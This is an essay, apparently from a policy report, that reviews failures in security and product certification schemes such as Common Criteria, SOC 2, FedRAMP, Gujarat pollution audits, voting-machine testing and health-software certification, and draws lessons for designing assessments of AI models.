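Two flaws in chips made by Infineon, a German semiconductor company, show what even demanding evaluations can miss. The first, ROCA, became public in 2017 and affected a certified software library that created keys for RSA, a widely used encryption method. RSA is secure only if nobody can work out two secret prime numbers from their product, which is public. Infineon's library chose primes with a recognisable pattern, which made it practical to calculate the private key from the public one without touching the chip.

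Estonia's national identity cards used the library. The government learned of the problem only in early September 2017, close to local elections in which citizens could use the cards to vote online. An Austrian health provider had reported the flaw in a memo sent to all EU members in June, but the memo named two other products. This did not alert the government, because Estonia's cards contained a different certified chip with the same faulty library. Janovsky and colleagues, two of whom had helped discover ROCA, later linked 16 certificates directly to the flaw and found 119 more that referred to those 16.

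Thomas Roche (2024), in *EUCLEAK*, describes the second flaw, which affected a common method of making digital signatures called ECDSA. For each signature the chip picks a secret random number *k*, which it uses only once, and calculates

*s* = *k*⁻¹(*h* + *rd*) mod *N*

Here *d* is the private key, *h* is a digest of the message, *r* is a number derived from *k*, and *N* is a public constant. The signature consists of *r* and *s*. Anyone who learns *k* can rearrange the formula and obtain the private key:

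*d* = *r*⁻¹(*ks* − *h*) mod *N*

Infineon's library disguised *k* by multiplying it by another random number before calculating the inverse. But the steps of that calculation took slightly different times for different values. Roche measured the timings with an electromagnetic probe held over the chip and used them to recover the disguised value. The random multiplier was only 32 bits long, so he could search through the possibilities to find *k*. An attacker would need a few minutes with the opened device, equipment that Roche prices at about €10,000, and up to a day of computing. The attack worked on a YubiKey 5Ci, a small device used to log in to websites, and would let a thief clone its login credentials.

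Roche estimates that the flaw went unnoticed for 14 years and about 80 evaluations. His breakdown by chip family gives 77 evaluations and 27 reviews of smaller changes. The assessors tested the chips at the top two of five grades for vulnerability assessment. Unlike Roche, they had access to the source code.

The 80 evaluations cannot have been independent searches with a reasonable chance of success. If each had even a 5% chance of finding the flaw, independently of the others, the chance that all 80 would miss it is under 2%. Laboratories reuse results from earlier evaluations of related products, and the same laboratory usually does the re-evaluations. Specialists also shared a blind spot because, as far as Roche knows, nobody had attacked this form of the calculation this way before, and some experts considered it safe. German and Dutch certifiers require a new evaluation of the oldest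 part of a layered product every 18 months, but repeating an evaluation helps little if the assessor looks for the same things each time.

Such a miss can affect more products when they share components. In *Chain of trust*, Janovsky and colleagues found that 62% of certified smartcards reuse parts of other certified products, and that at least 10% of all certified products rely on just a dozen components. Many AI products likewise run on a few underlying models. A certifier who finds a flaw in one of those models will need a list of every certificate that depends on that model.

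### What evaluations catch

A fair assessment of Common Criteria has to include the flaws that laboratories find and vendors fix before approval. None of these studies counts them, and the official documents seldom give enough detail to do so. In the public report on Windows 2000, the section for evaluators' comments reads in full "There are no Evaluator Comments", and the detailed test results are proprietary. Janovsky and colleagues note that the steps, tools and results of a laboratory's work are often confidential, so nobody else can repeat it. SAIC did write extra tests to fill gaps in Microsoft's, so the evaluation added some scrutiny, but outsiders cannot tell whether those tests found anything.

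The defence is strongest for smartcards and similar chips. Laboratories assume that an attacker has the chip in hand, and they try to extract its secrets with specialised equipment. Roche, whose company tests such chips, had to work on EUCLEAK on and off for two years. He still advises people to keep using the affected login devices because they protect against fake websites that steal passwords, which are a far more common danger than a thief probing the chip. He also regards the laboratories as highly skilled.

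The public record of smartcard flaws also looks good, but it is hard to interpret. Janovsky and colleagues found only two distinct smartcard flaws in the national database, affecting 23 certificates. They point out that the smartcard industry doesn't mainly use the database to report flaws, so the low count may reflect secrecy as much as quality.

Scheme owners could settle much of this argument cheaply. They could require each laboratory to report the number and severity of the flaws it found and how many the vendor fixed, and they could publish the totals once the repairs were complete. They could also plant flaws in some products, as Rahaman and colleagues did with their online shop, to measure how many each laboratory misses. An AI scheme should include both measures from the beginning, because laboratories and vendors will have more reason to resist them once they are used to confidentiality.

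### Cost, delay and patches

An evaluation takes months or years and can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. *A Quantitative Analysis of Common Criteria Certification Practice* (Kaluvuri, Bezzi and Roudier) reports that evaluation at a high assurance level, such as 4, takes one to two years, by which point the vendor has often released a new version. A Symantec manager complained to Route Fifty that buyers had to choose between an outdated product that had been evaluated and a current one that hadn't. Paller thought the process would be acceptable if it cost $10,000 and took a few weeks.

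A certificate covers only one version of a product. A company that installed the next security fix for Windows 2000 was therefore running a system that SAIC had not examined, although refusing the fix would have been worse. To reduce this problem, vendors can apply to maintain a certificate. The vendor analyses the effect of a change, and if the change is minor, the certification body can extend the certificate without a full evaluation. Major changes need a new assessment.

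In a 2014 study, Kaluvuri and colleagues analysed the security targets of 1,876 certified products to see how vendors used this option. Only about a fifth of the products were under maintenance, and the share was even lower among products other than smartcards. They then checked database products certified at level 4 or slightly above for known flaws, and found them in 85% of those without maintenance and 25% of those with it.

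That difference does not prove that maintenance makes products safer. The researchers matched products to flaws by hand in a small category, and did not establish that the flaws affected the certified configurations. Vendors who pay for maintenance may also be more careful, or their products may be newer. The low take-up of maintenance is a more reliable finding, and it suggests that most vendors treat certification as a one-time event.

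Maintenance can also leave a flaw in place. Janovsky and colleagues read 25 maintenance updates for products found to have flaws after certification. In one, the vendor kept a vulnerable feature and changed the manual to make sure users left it switched off. In several others, vendors argued that the flaws were outside the target of evaluation, but gave their reasons only in confidential reports. A narrow boundary can thus help a product keep its certificate long after the original evaluation, despite known flaws.

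Certified hardware is even harder to repair. Owners cannot update the software in older YubiKeys or in most Infineon chips already in use. Infineon had written a corrected library by July 2024, but as far as Roche knew in September, it had not yet passed an evaluation.

Certificates seldom seem to end because of a known flaw. Janovsky and colleagues identified 43 certificates that were valid for less than a year, probably because someone ended them early. Only two of the certified products had a flaw in the database. The official lists do not include the reason a certificate ended, so a buyer cannot distinguish a product with a serious defect from one the vendor stopped selling.

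### From levels to profiles

The US and European schemes have responded to these problems in different ways. In the US, NIAP stopped using assurance levels and now accepts only products that follow an approved protection profile, which sets out the required functions and the tests for each. A firewall vendor can no longer set its own evaluation boundary or choose assumptions that favor its product. *CC Statistics 2024*, by the Spanish testing laboratory jtsec, lists 73 US certificates for that year, all based on a profile without an assurance level. A 2007 list of 186 products validated under the US scheme gave a level for every one.

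Profiles have also become much more common elsewhere. Kaluvuri and colleagues found that on average only 14% of certified products followed one. By 2024 the figure was 85%, according to jtsec, although the two studies may have counted slightly differently. The countries in the recognition agreement encouraged the use of profiles in 2014, when they limited automatic recognition to level 2 for products that do not follow a jointly written one. Kaluvuri and colleagues also found that products with the same profile could differ considerably in the security functions they covered.

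A fixed list of tests makes results easier to compare and repeat, and laboratories can automate much of the work. But vendors know the tests in advance, and a laboratory that only follows the list will not find an unexpected flaw such as EUCLEAK. Wijen described this difficulty with uniform rules in a field that nobody fully understands.

European certifiers have kept the levels. Of the 382 products that jtsec counted worldwide in 2024, 186 were at level 4 or above, mostly from France, the Netherlands and Germany, where smartcard evaluation is concentrated. A single European Union scheme, EUCC, has applied to this work since 27 February 2025. National schemes had until 27 February 2026 to finish evaluations already under way, so EU vendors now obtain new Common Criteria certificates through EUCC.

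EUCC keeps the Common Criteria method but awards one of two grades, "substantial" or "high", depending on how capable an attacker the assessor must simulate. Certificates last at most five years. Holders must monitor their products for new flaws and analyse the impact of any they find, and the scheme includes a procedure for approving patches. These rules address several of the weaknesses described above, but EUCC is too new for anyone to know whether its certificates will be more reliable.

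A scheme for AI models could use both approaches. A public profile would specify the users, tools and kinds of misuse that every assessor has to consider, so that developers could not choose easy conditions. The grade would depend on how much time and skill the assessors had put into trying to defeat the model's safeguards by methods the profile does not list.

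## Choosing and paying the assessor: SOC 2 reports and federal cloud approvals

Common Criteria laboratories, card-security scanners and Gujarat's pollution auditors traditionally take their fees from the firms they examine. So do the assessors behind SOC 2 reports and FedRAMP approvals, two of the main forms of security assurance in the United States. Buyers of business software routinely ask the seller for a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on how the seller protects customers' data. FedRAMP, the federal government's approval scheme for cloud services, adds a government office that reads the assessor's work before approving a product.

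### How a SOC 2 report comes about

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) writes the rules for SOC 2 (SOC stands for System and Organization Controls). A company that wants a report first describes the system that holds its customers' data and the controls that protect it, such as closing a departing employee's accounts within a day. Management signs a statement that the description is accurate and the controls are suitable. An accounting firm then tests these claims against the AICPA's criteria and signs an opinion. SOC 2 is therefore an attestation in the accountants' sense, although companies often call themselves "SOC 2 certified".

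In a Type 1 report, the auditor gives an opinion on the description and the design of the controls as of a single date. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, usually three to twelve months. For the rule about departing employees, a Type 1 auditor would check that the rule exists and makes sense. A Type 2 auditor might also pick 25 people who left during the period and look up when the company closed their accounts. If two accounts had stayed open for a month, the auditor would list the exceptions and decide whether they were serious enough to qualify the opinion.

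A clean SOC 2 report covers less than many buyers assume. In IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), the security adviser Jeff Brown points out that a Type 2 report was never a guarantee of security, because it covers only selected controls during a limited period. The audited company chooses which system the report covers and writes the controls, much as a Common Criteria vendor writes its own security target.

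Auditors also differ in how thoroughly they test. KPMG's *Beyond compliance* advises buyers that inspecting records or repeating a sample of transactions gives stronger evidence than watching staff or asking them questions. It adds that generic descriptions of tests may indicate shallow work. KPMG sells these audits and gains when buyers distrust smaller firms, but buyers can apply the advice to any firm's report, including KPMG's.

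### Why a lenient auditor gets more work

A company that needs a SOC 2 report to win a contract has reason to pick a cheap and lenient auditor, as does a shop that needs a card-security certificate. The customer may not object, since its purchasing department often needs only a report to keep on file.

Compliance software adds another conflict of interest. These platforms collect evidence for the audit, supply standard policies and often introduce the client to an auditor. Their selling point is that customers pass quickly, so an auditor that gets most of its work through one platform may lose hundreds of clients by being too strict, rather than only the client it was strict with.

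Members of the AICPA's own SOC 2 working group warned about this market in the Journal of Accountancy article *Promises of fast and easy threaten SOC credibility*, shortly before it became a scandal. They worried that templates would lead to boilerplate reports. Experienced customers would reject these reports, and companies could be left unaware of real gaps.

### Delve

The compliance software company Delve, founded in 2023, promised to use AI to make companies compliant within days, and it reached a valuation of $300 million. On 19 March 2026, a pseudonymous client accused it of faking compliance for hundreds of customers (DeepDelver, 2026, *Delve*).

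The accusations drew on the experience of several clients and on a spreadsheet of audit reports that had been publicly accessible online. DeepDelver alleged that Delve wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions before any auditor had looked at the evidence, and that two audit firms, Accorp and Gradient, signed the results for more than 99% of clients over six months. The platform allegedly offered clients ready-made minutes of board meetings that had never happened, and gave them a public page listing security measures before the clients had done any work. According to Sulat's *The $300 million compliance factory that certified nothing*, the investigation found the same string of text in 493 of 494 leaked reports.

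Delve denied the allegations, blaming fabricated claims, selected screenshots and data taken out of context. It said its policy templates were standard in the industry and its platform ran more than 600 automated tests. According to The American Bazaar, Delve also said that customers could bring their own auditor or choose one from its network, and that auditors, not Delve, issued the reports. Delve's founders called the posts a targeted cyberattack and a smear campaign. Accorp denied any affiliation with Delve, according to the consultants' blog Development Corporate.

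Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Auditors use a lot of standard wording, so a sentence shared by 493 reports proves little unless it describes something that should differ between companies, such as test results. Infinity Compliance describes the leaked files as drafts, and a draft might contain placeholder conclusions that an auditor later replaced. A template for board minutes is harmless if the board then meets and fills it in.

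But Delve's denials also leave the central accusation open. The company told customers that it had "never signed an audit report", which could be true even if it wrote reports that auditors then signed without checking. The auditors' working papers would settle much of the dispute, together with records of when each conclusion was written and when the client supplied the evidence.

The price DeepDelver reports is also suspicious. Delve allegedly first asked $15,000 for SOC 2, then came down to $6,000 with a certificate under ISO 27001 (an international security management standard) and a 200-hour penetration test included. If all $6,000 had gone to the penetration testers, they would have earned $30 an hour, with nothing left for the two audits. An investor-funded startup may sell at a loss to win customers, so the price alone doesn't prove that nobody did the work.

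The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reported in April that the start-up programme Y Combinator had removed Delve from its directory, which one founder described as "parting ways". The removal was a business decision and established nothing about the audits. The newspaper reported no court ruling or AICPA verdict, and the trade publication Corporate Compliance Insights stressed that the allegations remained unproven.

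In May 2026, the AICPA responded to wider concerns about SOC 2 by issuing guidance to peer reviewers, the accountants who inspect other firms' work, on the risks of high-volume SOC 2 auditing (Journal of Accountancy, *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*). Scape, a software company and Delve customer, noted in *Our response to the Delve compliance report* that its auditor, Accorp, had been through AICPA peer review, but it still commissioned a new independent review of its compliance.

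Whatever Delve did, the buyers its customers sold to were badly placed to notice a problem. Each buyer normally received one report, in confidence, and a boilerplate report can look thorough on its own. The repetition became obvious only when somebody could compare hundreds of reports.

### FedRAMP and a second reader

The Obama administration created FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, so that agencies would not each have to vet the same cloud service. The provider hires and pays an accredited assessor to test the service against federal security requirements. On the most common route, an agency that wants the service reviews the results and authorises it for its own use. If FedRAMP's staff then examine and approve the authorisation package, other agencies can reuse it.

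ProPublica reported in 2026 that the process had failed at several points for GCC High, a version of Microsoft's office software for sensitive government data. Its reporters used internal memos, emails and minutes, and interviewed seven current and former government employees and contractors. The Justice Department authorised GCC High in early 2020, relying partly on an assessor that Microsoft had paid. FedRAMP's reviewers then asked for diagrams showing where the system encrypted data as it moved between servers. The reviewers said Amazon and Google routinely supplied such diagrams. Microsoft sent a paper on its encryption strategy that left out where data was encrypted and decrypted.

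Two of Microsoft's assessors, Coalfire and Kratos, also had trouble getting information. A former reviewer told ProPublica that both privately admitted they could not get what they needed for a proper assessment. FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to share such concerns confidentially if they were unwilling to raise them with clients or put them in official reports. This revealed problems, but it also meant FedRAMP knew the official reports might be incomplete.

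Kratos rejects this account. It stands by its recommendation of GCC High, says Microsoft supplied all the required diagrams, and denies that it would ever approve a product it couldn't fully examine. FedRAMP thought Kratos should have pushed Microsoft harder, and put Kratos on a corrective plan that could have ended in the loss of its accreditation. Microsoft says it provided comprehensive documentation, and John Bergin, its main contact with the programme, told ProPublica that FedRAMP had no standard for the drawings it wanted. He also argued that an office that approves assessors should accept their answers or take its complaints to them. His argument has some merit, but following it would leave no remedy when an assessor has approved a product without enough evidence.

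In October 2023, after 480 hours of work and 18 technical sessions, FedRAMP ended its review and told Microsoft to start again. The Justice Department, which was already using GCC High, sided with Microsoft. A new FedRAMP director restarted the review in 2024 with a different team, which finished reviewing only two of the product's many services. The team found fundamental problems, including with how promptly Microsoft fixed vulnerabilities, and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture".

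FedRAMP approved GCC High anyway on 26 December 2024, with conditions and a cover report warning of unknown risks. The team reasoned that refusal would disrupt the agencies already using it. FedRAMP's rules had allowed them to adopt the product during the review, which lasted nearly five years. Its public marketplace had also listed GCC High as "in process", which was useful advertising for Microsoft.

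FedRAMP approved GCC High even though its own experts said they could not assess it. That is a serious failure, though it may not be a false pass, because ProPublica did not show that GCC High sends data unencrypted. The experts had also missed that Microsoft used engineers in China to maintain Justice Department systems, despite the department's ban on non-US citizens doing such work. Justice officials learned this from ProPublica's reporting, although Microsoft says it had told them about foreign engineers before 2020. Microsoft has since ended the practice.

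The General Services Administration, which houses FedRAMP, told ProPublica that the programme had undergone "significant reforms to strengthen governance", but the quoted statement does not describe them. The Trump administration cut its staff to about two dozen and its budget to $10 million, the lowest in a decade, while approvals reached record numbers. Former staff told ProPublica that FedRAMP was now little more than a rubber stamp. If each employee worked 1,800 hours a year and did nothing but reviews, the office could review about 90 products a year at 480 hours each, the amount of time that had not been enough for GCC High.

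FedRAMP's stated purpose has also narrowed. A 2024 White House memo required it to analyse and validate providers' security claims. The agency that runs FedRAMP now says the programme's job is to give other agencies enough information to decide for themselves whether a service is secure enough, and that it does not make that decision for them. Many agencies lack the staff to assess this themselves, so they depend on the assessor the provider paid.

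### What changed the auditors in Gujarat

The experiment in Gujarat is the best evidence on whether different terms of employment make assessors more honest. Under the old system, the regulator re-approved audit teams every two years, limited each team to 15 plants a year, barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could strike off auditors for false reports. But plants still chose their auditors and paid them about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, when a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost roughly 40,000 to carry out. Duflo and colleagues inferred that auditors often skipped some of the measurements.

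Under the new terms, auditors received 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and a modest profit. Technicians from engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings without warning, usually about ten days later. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

| | Old terms | New terms |
|---|---|---|
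| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | 5% |
| Auditors' particle readings just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat particle readings just under the limit | 19% | 14% |

The last two rows show that some false reporting continued, since auditors on the new terms still reported far more plants just under the limit than the technicians did. The improvement was still large, and it did not come from finding more honest people, because the audit firms that worked under both sets of terms in the same season reported higher pollution at the plants where the new terms applied.

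Pollution from the plants also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because the dirtiest plants cut back. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, a change small enough to be due to chance. This pattern fits the regulator's practice of saving its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the water or electricity of about a tenth of the plants, so they had good reason to fear an honest report.

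Two of the four changes may have had effects of their own. Reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped by 0.26 standard deviations, relative to the other plants, just when their auditors began to be paid for accuracy. Auditors working under the old terms also became more accurate after a technician re-checked one of their plants. Neither comparison was randomised, so other explanations remain possible.

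The comparison is relevant to most software schemes because they still let the applicant choose and pay the assessor. The blogger gulzar05 (2015) thought the result was obvious and the old system a straw man, because nobody should have expected honest audits from it. That objection is weaker because such arrangements are still common. But the comparison probably overstates the gain for a scheme whose assessors already charge enough to do the work properly.

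In 2015, Gujarat's regulator began requiring random assignment of auditors, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* reports that India's national environmental audit rules of 2025 also use random selection. But Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) notes that the rules do not address conflicts of interest arising from how auditors are paid, and leave fees to later guidelines.

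### Re-checking software

Security is harder to re-check than chimney emissions. A technician can return to a chimney ten days later and measure the same pollutant with the same equipment. But by the time anyone re-checks a Type 2 report, the period it covers is over, and the company may have replaced the software, the staff and the controls.

A second auditor can still check some facts. For example, they can take the list of departing employees from the payroll, draw a new sample and compare the departure dates with the system's records of when those employees' accounts were closed. If the first auditor reported no exceptions and the second finds ten, the difference needs explaining. The scheme owner would have to require companies to keep these records and protect them against later editing.

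Judgements are more difficult, because two honest auditors may disagree about whether a risk assessment is good enough. The GCC High review is somewhat encouraging, because the second FedRAMP team set aside the argument about diagrams, examined other evidence and still reached much the same conclusion as the first. But both teams worked for the same office, and the second may well have known the first team's conclusion. A better test would give both teams the same evidence and hide the first team's verdict from the second.

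Imperfect re-checks can still deter fraud. Suppose an audit firm invents the results in 10 of its reports each year, and the scheme owner re-checks each report with 20% probability. If a re-check always exposes invented results, the firm has an 89% chance of being caught at least once that year. If a re-check exposes them only half the time, the chance is still 65%. But if the scheme owner also re-checks only 5% of reports, the chance falls to 22%, and a dishonest firm might take the risk.

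Re-checks are less effective at catching honest mistakes. A second expert who knows the same methods may overlook the same flaw, as the 80 evaluations that missed EUCLEAK suggest. If pay for accuracy is based on the number of problems found, auditors will report trivial ones. It would be safer to base it on whether their findings match the re-check on specific facts, such as how many accounts stayed open.

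An AI model may be easier to re-check than a company's security practices if the developer keeps the exact version the assessor tested. A second assessor can then run the same tests on the same model, repeating them enough times to account for random variation in its answers.

### Choosing among the remedies

The most direct way to keep applicants from seeking out a lenient assessor is to choose the assessor for them. Rotation still lets the applicant pick the next assessor, and Gujarat's three-year limit on keeping the same auditor did not prevent widespread false reports. Random assignment can send a cloud specialist to examine a payroll system, so a scheme owner should draw from assessors qualified for the product. This may be impossible in a field with only two or three competent firms.

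Paying assessors from a central pool of fees stops the applicant from rewarding a favourable report with prompt payment or more work. The pool needs reliable funding, and the Gujarat experiment did not test whether plants would accept a levy, because the researchers raised the money for the study. Duflo and colleagues also argue that fixed fees and assignment depend on each other. Plants could still shop around if fees were fixed but auditors were not assigned, and assigned auditors could not afford to take the measurements if they were paid too little.

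Auditors can be held liable for false reports, though usually long after people have relied on them. In May 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission issued an order against the audit firm BF Borgers, which it had charged with fraud. According to Winston & Strawn's *SEC charges audit firm BF Borgers with fraud*, BF Borgers' clients then had to hire new auditors to examine the affected financial information. That gives companies a reason to avoid suspiciously cheap auditors. SOC 2 is voluntary, so it is mostly up to customers to demand a new report when an auditor loses credibility.

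Applicants can also mislead honest assessors, so the law has to cover applicants too. US prosecutors have charged a former Accenture employee with hiding a cloud platform's deficiencies from its assessors. She has pleaded not guilty. ProPublica points out that the Justice Department decides whether to bring such cases, which is awkward where GCC High is concerned because the department had pressed for its approval.

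Publishing reports would let outsiders compare auditors, but full security reports can help attackers. A scheme owner could instead collect every report, search them for copied test results, and publish each assessor's refusals, exceptions and re-check results. This would take little work compared with re-examining products, and the search would reveal, without depending on a leak, the kind of repetition that DeepDelver claims to have found.

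Assessors should also send their findings to the scheme owner and the applicant at the same time. FedRAMP's confidential channel existed because assessors were reluctant to write criticism that clients would see. An assessor who depends on the client for future work will probably still be reluctant, so direct reporting would work best combined with assigning assessors to applicants.

The best place for a new scheme to start is to assign assessors, re-check their work at random, and set fees high enough to pay for it. The scheme owner also needs a way to refuse a product that people already use. It could cap the number of users during the review, refuse the product if evidence is still missing after a deadline, and require early customers to keep a plan for switching to something else. FedRAMP had none of these protections in the GCC High case. Its reviewers had doubts, and no applicant had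 paid them to suppress those doubts, but FedRAMP still approved the product.

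## Testing the product: voting machines, health software and lottery machines

An assessor who is well paid and independent of the applicant can still run the wrong tests. Voting machines, health apps, medical record systems and lottery computers had all passed some outside check before other people examined them and found serious problems. The first checks failed for different reasons, and a scheme owner needs to know the reason in each case because a fix for one kind of failure may not prevent another.

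### Voting machines in California

The Help America Vote Act of 2002 made the US Election Assistance Commission responsible for testing and certifying voting systems. Wilkey (2007) told the commissioners in *Approval to Terminate the Review of CIBER's application* that the agency first had to develop a way to accredit independent laboratories, with NIST evaluating them. The federal programme was voluntary, but California required systems to meet the 2002 federal standards before it would approve them.

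In the summer of 2007, California asked University of California scientists to re-examine three voting systems it had already certified, from Diebold, Hart InterCivic and Sequoia. According to UC Santa Barbara, 43 of the state's 58 counties, with 9 million registered voters, used them. Government Technology reported that the teams spent two months examining the hardware, software, source code, documents and accessibility. They took their definitions of security and accuracy from the same 2002 standards.

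Matt Bishop, who oversaw the teams that attacked the equipment, reported in the California Secretary of State's *Overview of Red Team Reports* that they could compromise all three systems. The Santa Barbara team got past both the physical and software protections of the Sequoia machines and showed how a determined attacker could change or invalidate election results.

Other teams read the source code. Sherr, Stegers and Yee (2007) found significant security weaknesses throughout the Sequoia system. *Source Code Review of the Hart InterCivic Voting System* (Inguva, Rescorla and colleagues, 2007) included the back-office programs that configure the polling-place machines and collect their data. In *California source code study results*, Rubin (2007) quoted the reviewers' conclusions that many attacks on the Hart system would be "extremely hard to detect and correct", and that design flaws in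 Diebold's software could let attackers affect election outcomes.

Bishop's teams had instructions to ignore safeguards outside the equipment, such as a county's procedures. A county that seals its machines and watches who handles them could block some of these attacks, so the results do not show how easy it would have been to rig a real election. Three systems is also a small sample, and California did not pick them at random. Still, if only half of all certified systems had been this weak, the chance of three randomly chosen systems all failing would have been one in eight.

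The laboratories that passed these systems had either not tried such attacks or tried them and failed. Their testing may have been careless. *U.S. Bars Lab From Testing Electronic Voting* (Drew, 2007) reported in January 2007 that federal officials had temporarily barred Ciber, the company that had tested most of the country's electronic voting systems, from approving new machines. The officials found that Ciber was not following its quality-control procedures and could not document that it was running all the required tests.

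Ciber had applied for interim accreditation, which the Election Assistance Commission introduced in July 2006 because it did not expect NIST's list of recommended laboratories until 2007. Two other laboratories received it but Ciber never did, according to the commission's *Interim Accreditation*. In June 2007 the commission told state officials that it had ended the application because Ciber had not reported a change in key staff, and that it had found other "nonconformities" (Election Assistance Commission, 2007). Ciber later became the fifth laboratory accredited under the permanent programme (Scoop, *Commission Accredits Fifth Voting System Test Lab*).

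Checking a laboratory's records is a sensible way to catch skipped tests, but missing records don't show which machines are unsafe. An accreditor who finds records missing should have somebody repeat the tests on products the laboratory has already passed.

The California Secretary of State's *Top-to-Bottom Review* page lists a withdrawal of approval dated 3 August 2007, days after the review teams finished. The state still allowed electronic voting under new conditions. EFF, a digital rights group, reported that these included looser audit rules and no cap on the number of electronic machines in some cases. A presidential primary was due the following February, so California, like FedRAMP with GCC High, was judging products that people already depended on.

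### Health apps approved for patients

England's National Health Service (NHS) opened a library of approved health apps in March 2013, meant to be suitable for doctors to recommend. Approval was supposed to ensure that the apps were clinically safe and complied with data protection law. For privacy, developers had to declare what data their app transmitted and show that they had registered with the data protection regulator, but neither step revealed whether the app encrypted any data.

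In *Unaddressed privacy risks in accredited health and wellness apps*, Huckvale, Prieto and colleagues (2015) tested 79 of the 88 apps in the library that July. Over six months, two researchers used the apps with invented personal details. They intercepted the phones' internet traffic to see what each app sent and whether it was encrypted, then examined the files the apps left on the phones and compared the apps' behaviour with their privacy policies.

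| Finding | Apps |
|---|---|
| Exchanged information with online services | 70 of 79 |
| Sent strong identifiers, such as names or email addresses | 35 of 70 |
| Sent those identifiers without encryption | 23 of 35 |
| Encrypted personal or sensitive information stored on the phone | 0 of 42 |
| Sent information that the app's privacy policy did not mention | 38 of 49 |
| Sent information that the policy expressly ruled out | 0 of 49 |

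The last two rows are easy to confuse. Developers hardly ever broke a specific promise, mainly because they had made so few. Only one case is arguable. *'Trust but verify'* (Wicks and Chiauzzi, 2015) described an app as sending identifying data that its policy called anonymous. In the original study, the app sent a fixed device identifier, which lets a company recognise the same phone without necessarily knowing whose it is.

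The unencrypted identifiers, found in 29% of the apps tested, are much stronger evidence of false passes. Four apps sent both health information and the user's identity unencrypted. Two others had flaws in their online services that gave access to other users' data. Huckvale and colleagues noted that many of the problems took little technical knowledge to find, so the library could have caught them by running each app and watching its traffic. The law already required developers to protect personal data, but the library took their word that they did.

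The study cannot show whether approved apps were safer than other health apps, because it had no comparison group. The researchers gave the library details of the vulnerabilities in November 2014. *Assessment of the Data Sharing and Privacy Practices of Smartphone Apps* links the library's closure in 2015 to the discovery that approved apps did not adequately disclose or protect personal data. Another certifier, Happtique, had already suspended its programme in late 2013 after some of its approved apps turned out to send personal information unencrypted.

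### Sixteen drug codes

From 2011, the US government paid doctors to use certified electronic health records. Medicare paid each doctor up to $43,720 over five years. To get a certificate, a vendor had to declare that its software met the government's criteria and pass tests at an accredited laboratory. The laboratory followed standard scripts, which vendors could read in advance.

One criterion required the software to write electronic prescriptions using RxNorm, a standard vocabulary with a code for every drug, formulation and dose, so that a pharmacy's computer could identify exactly what the doctor had ordered. The test script used 16 drugs. The Department of Justice's *United States' Complaint in Intervention* alleges that the vendor eClinicalWorks typed the codes for those 16 drugs directly into its software instead of connecting it to the full list. The product passed and received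 its certificate in July 2013.

In May 2015 the certifier retested the product as part of its surveillance, using the same 16 drugs. The product passed again, although it still could not send RxNorm codes for its customers' prescriptions. In December 2016, after learning of the investigation, the company told the government that it had not included the codes before August 2016.

eClinicalWorks used other drug codes in place of RxNorm, and some of them were wrong. According to the complaint, a business partner warned the company in 2014 and 2015 that it was sending prescriptions whose drug descriptions did not match their codes. The company later warned customers that a pharmacy might dispense the wrong drug or strength.

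The company and some of its staff agreed in 2017 to pay $155 million. The Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $155 Million* notes that the claims were allegations, with no determination of liability. The sum settled claims about kickbacks as well as the alleged cheating on the test. The settlement also required five years of outside oversight of the company's software quality. The chief executive, quoted in Healthcare Innovation's *eClinicalWorks Will Pay $155M to Settle False Claims Act Allegations*, said the settlement recognised that the company had addressed the issues.

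The certifier's two tests had not exposed the problem. Brendan Delaney, a software technician who had worked for New York City, sued on the government's behalf and received about $30 million. Seven Days reported that federal prosecutors in Vermont began investigating after one of them noticed that a software error may have contributed to a woman's death.

In 2023 a second vendor, NextGen, agreed to pay $31 million to settle claims against it, which suggests that eClinicalWorks was not an isolated case. The Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor NextGen Healthcare, Inc. To Pay $31 Million* describes an allegation that NextGen passed certification testing using an auxiliary product designed only to perform the test scripts, while the version it released could not properly record vital signs. NextGen also settled without a finding of liability.

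Drawing new drugs at random for each test would have caught a product that handled only 16 codes almost immediately. Random draws would be less likely to catch smaller gaps. A product that handles 95% of all codes correctly has a 44% chance of getting 16 random drugs right, but only a 5% chance with 60. Once a laboratory has automated the test, testing the extra drugs should cost very little.

### Fewer checks after certification

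The regulator, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health IT (ONC), had a rule that could have helped, which required certifiers to examine the software in use for a random sample of at least 2% of the certificates they had issued. In September 2017, months after the eClinicalWorks settlement, ONC (2017) announced that it would stop enforcing this rule so that certifiers could spend their limited resources on approving products under newer criteria and investigating complaints.

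ONC also let vendors declare their own compliance with some criteria. ONC's *Certification Program Updates to Support Efficiency & Reduce Burden* stressed that products still had to meet every criterion and that certifiers would investigate complaints. A critic quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *ONC scales back EHR certification process requirements, catching industry groups by surprise* feared that self-declaration could endanger patients. Complaints are a poor substitute for tests in a case like eClinicalWorks, because a doctor sending a prescription normally has no reason to look at the code attached to it.

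ONC has since cut 14 certification criteria and revised seven, as Vaidya (2026) reported in October in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*. According to Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, this was far milder than the overhaul ONC had proposed in December 2025. Cutting criteria does not necessarily make patients less safe, because a criterion that vendors can meet by typing in 16 codes protected few patients.

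### What happens after installation

Even an honest test of a vendor's product may be a poor guide to the version a hospital uses. Hospitals decide which drug warnings to switch on, and the certification programme did not assess those choices. The Leapfrog Group, a patient-safety organisation, offers hospitals a test that does assess them. Staff enter invented patients into the hospital's working system, prescribe drugs that would harm them, and record whether the system gives a warning.

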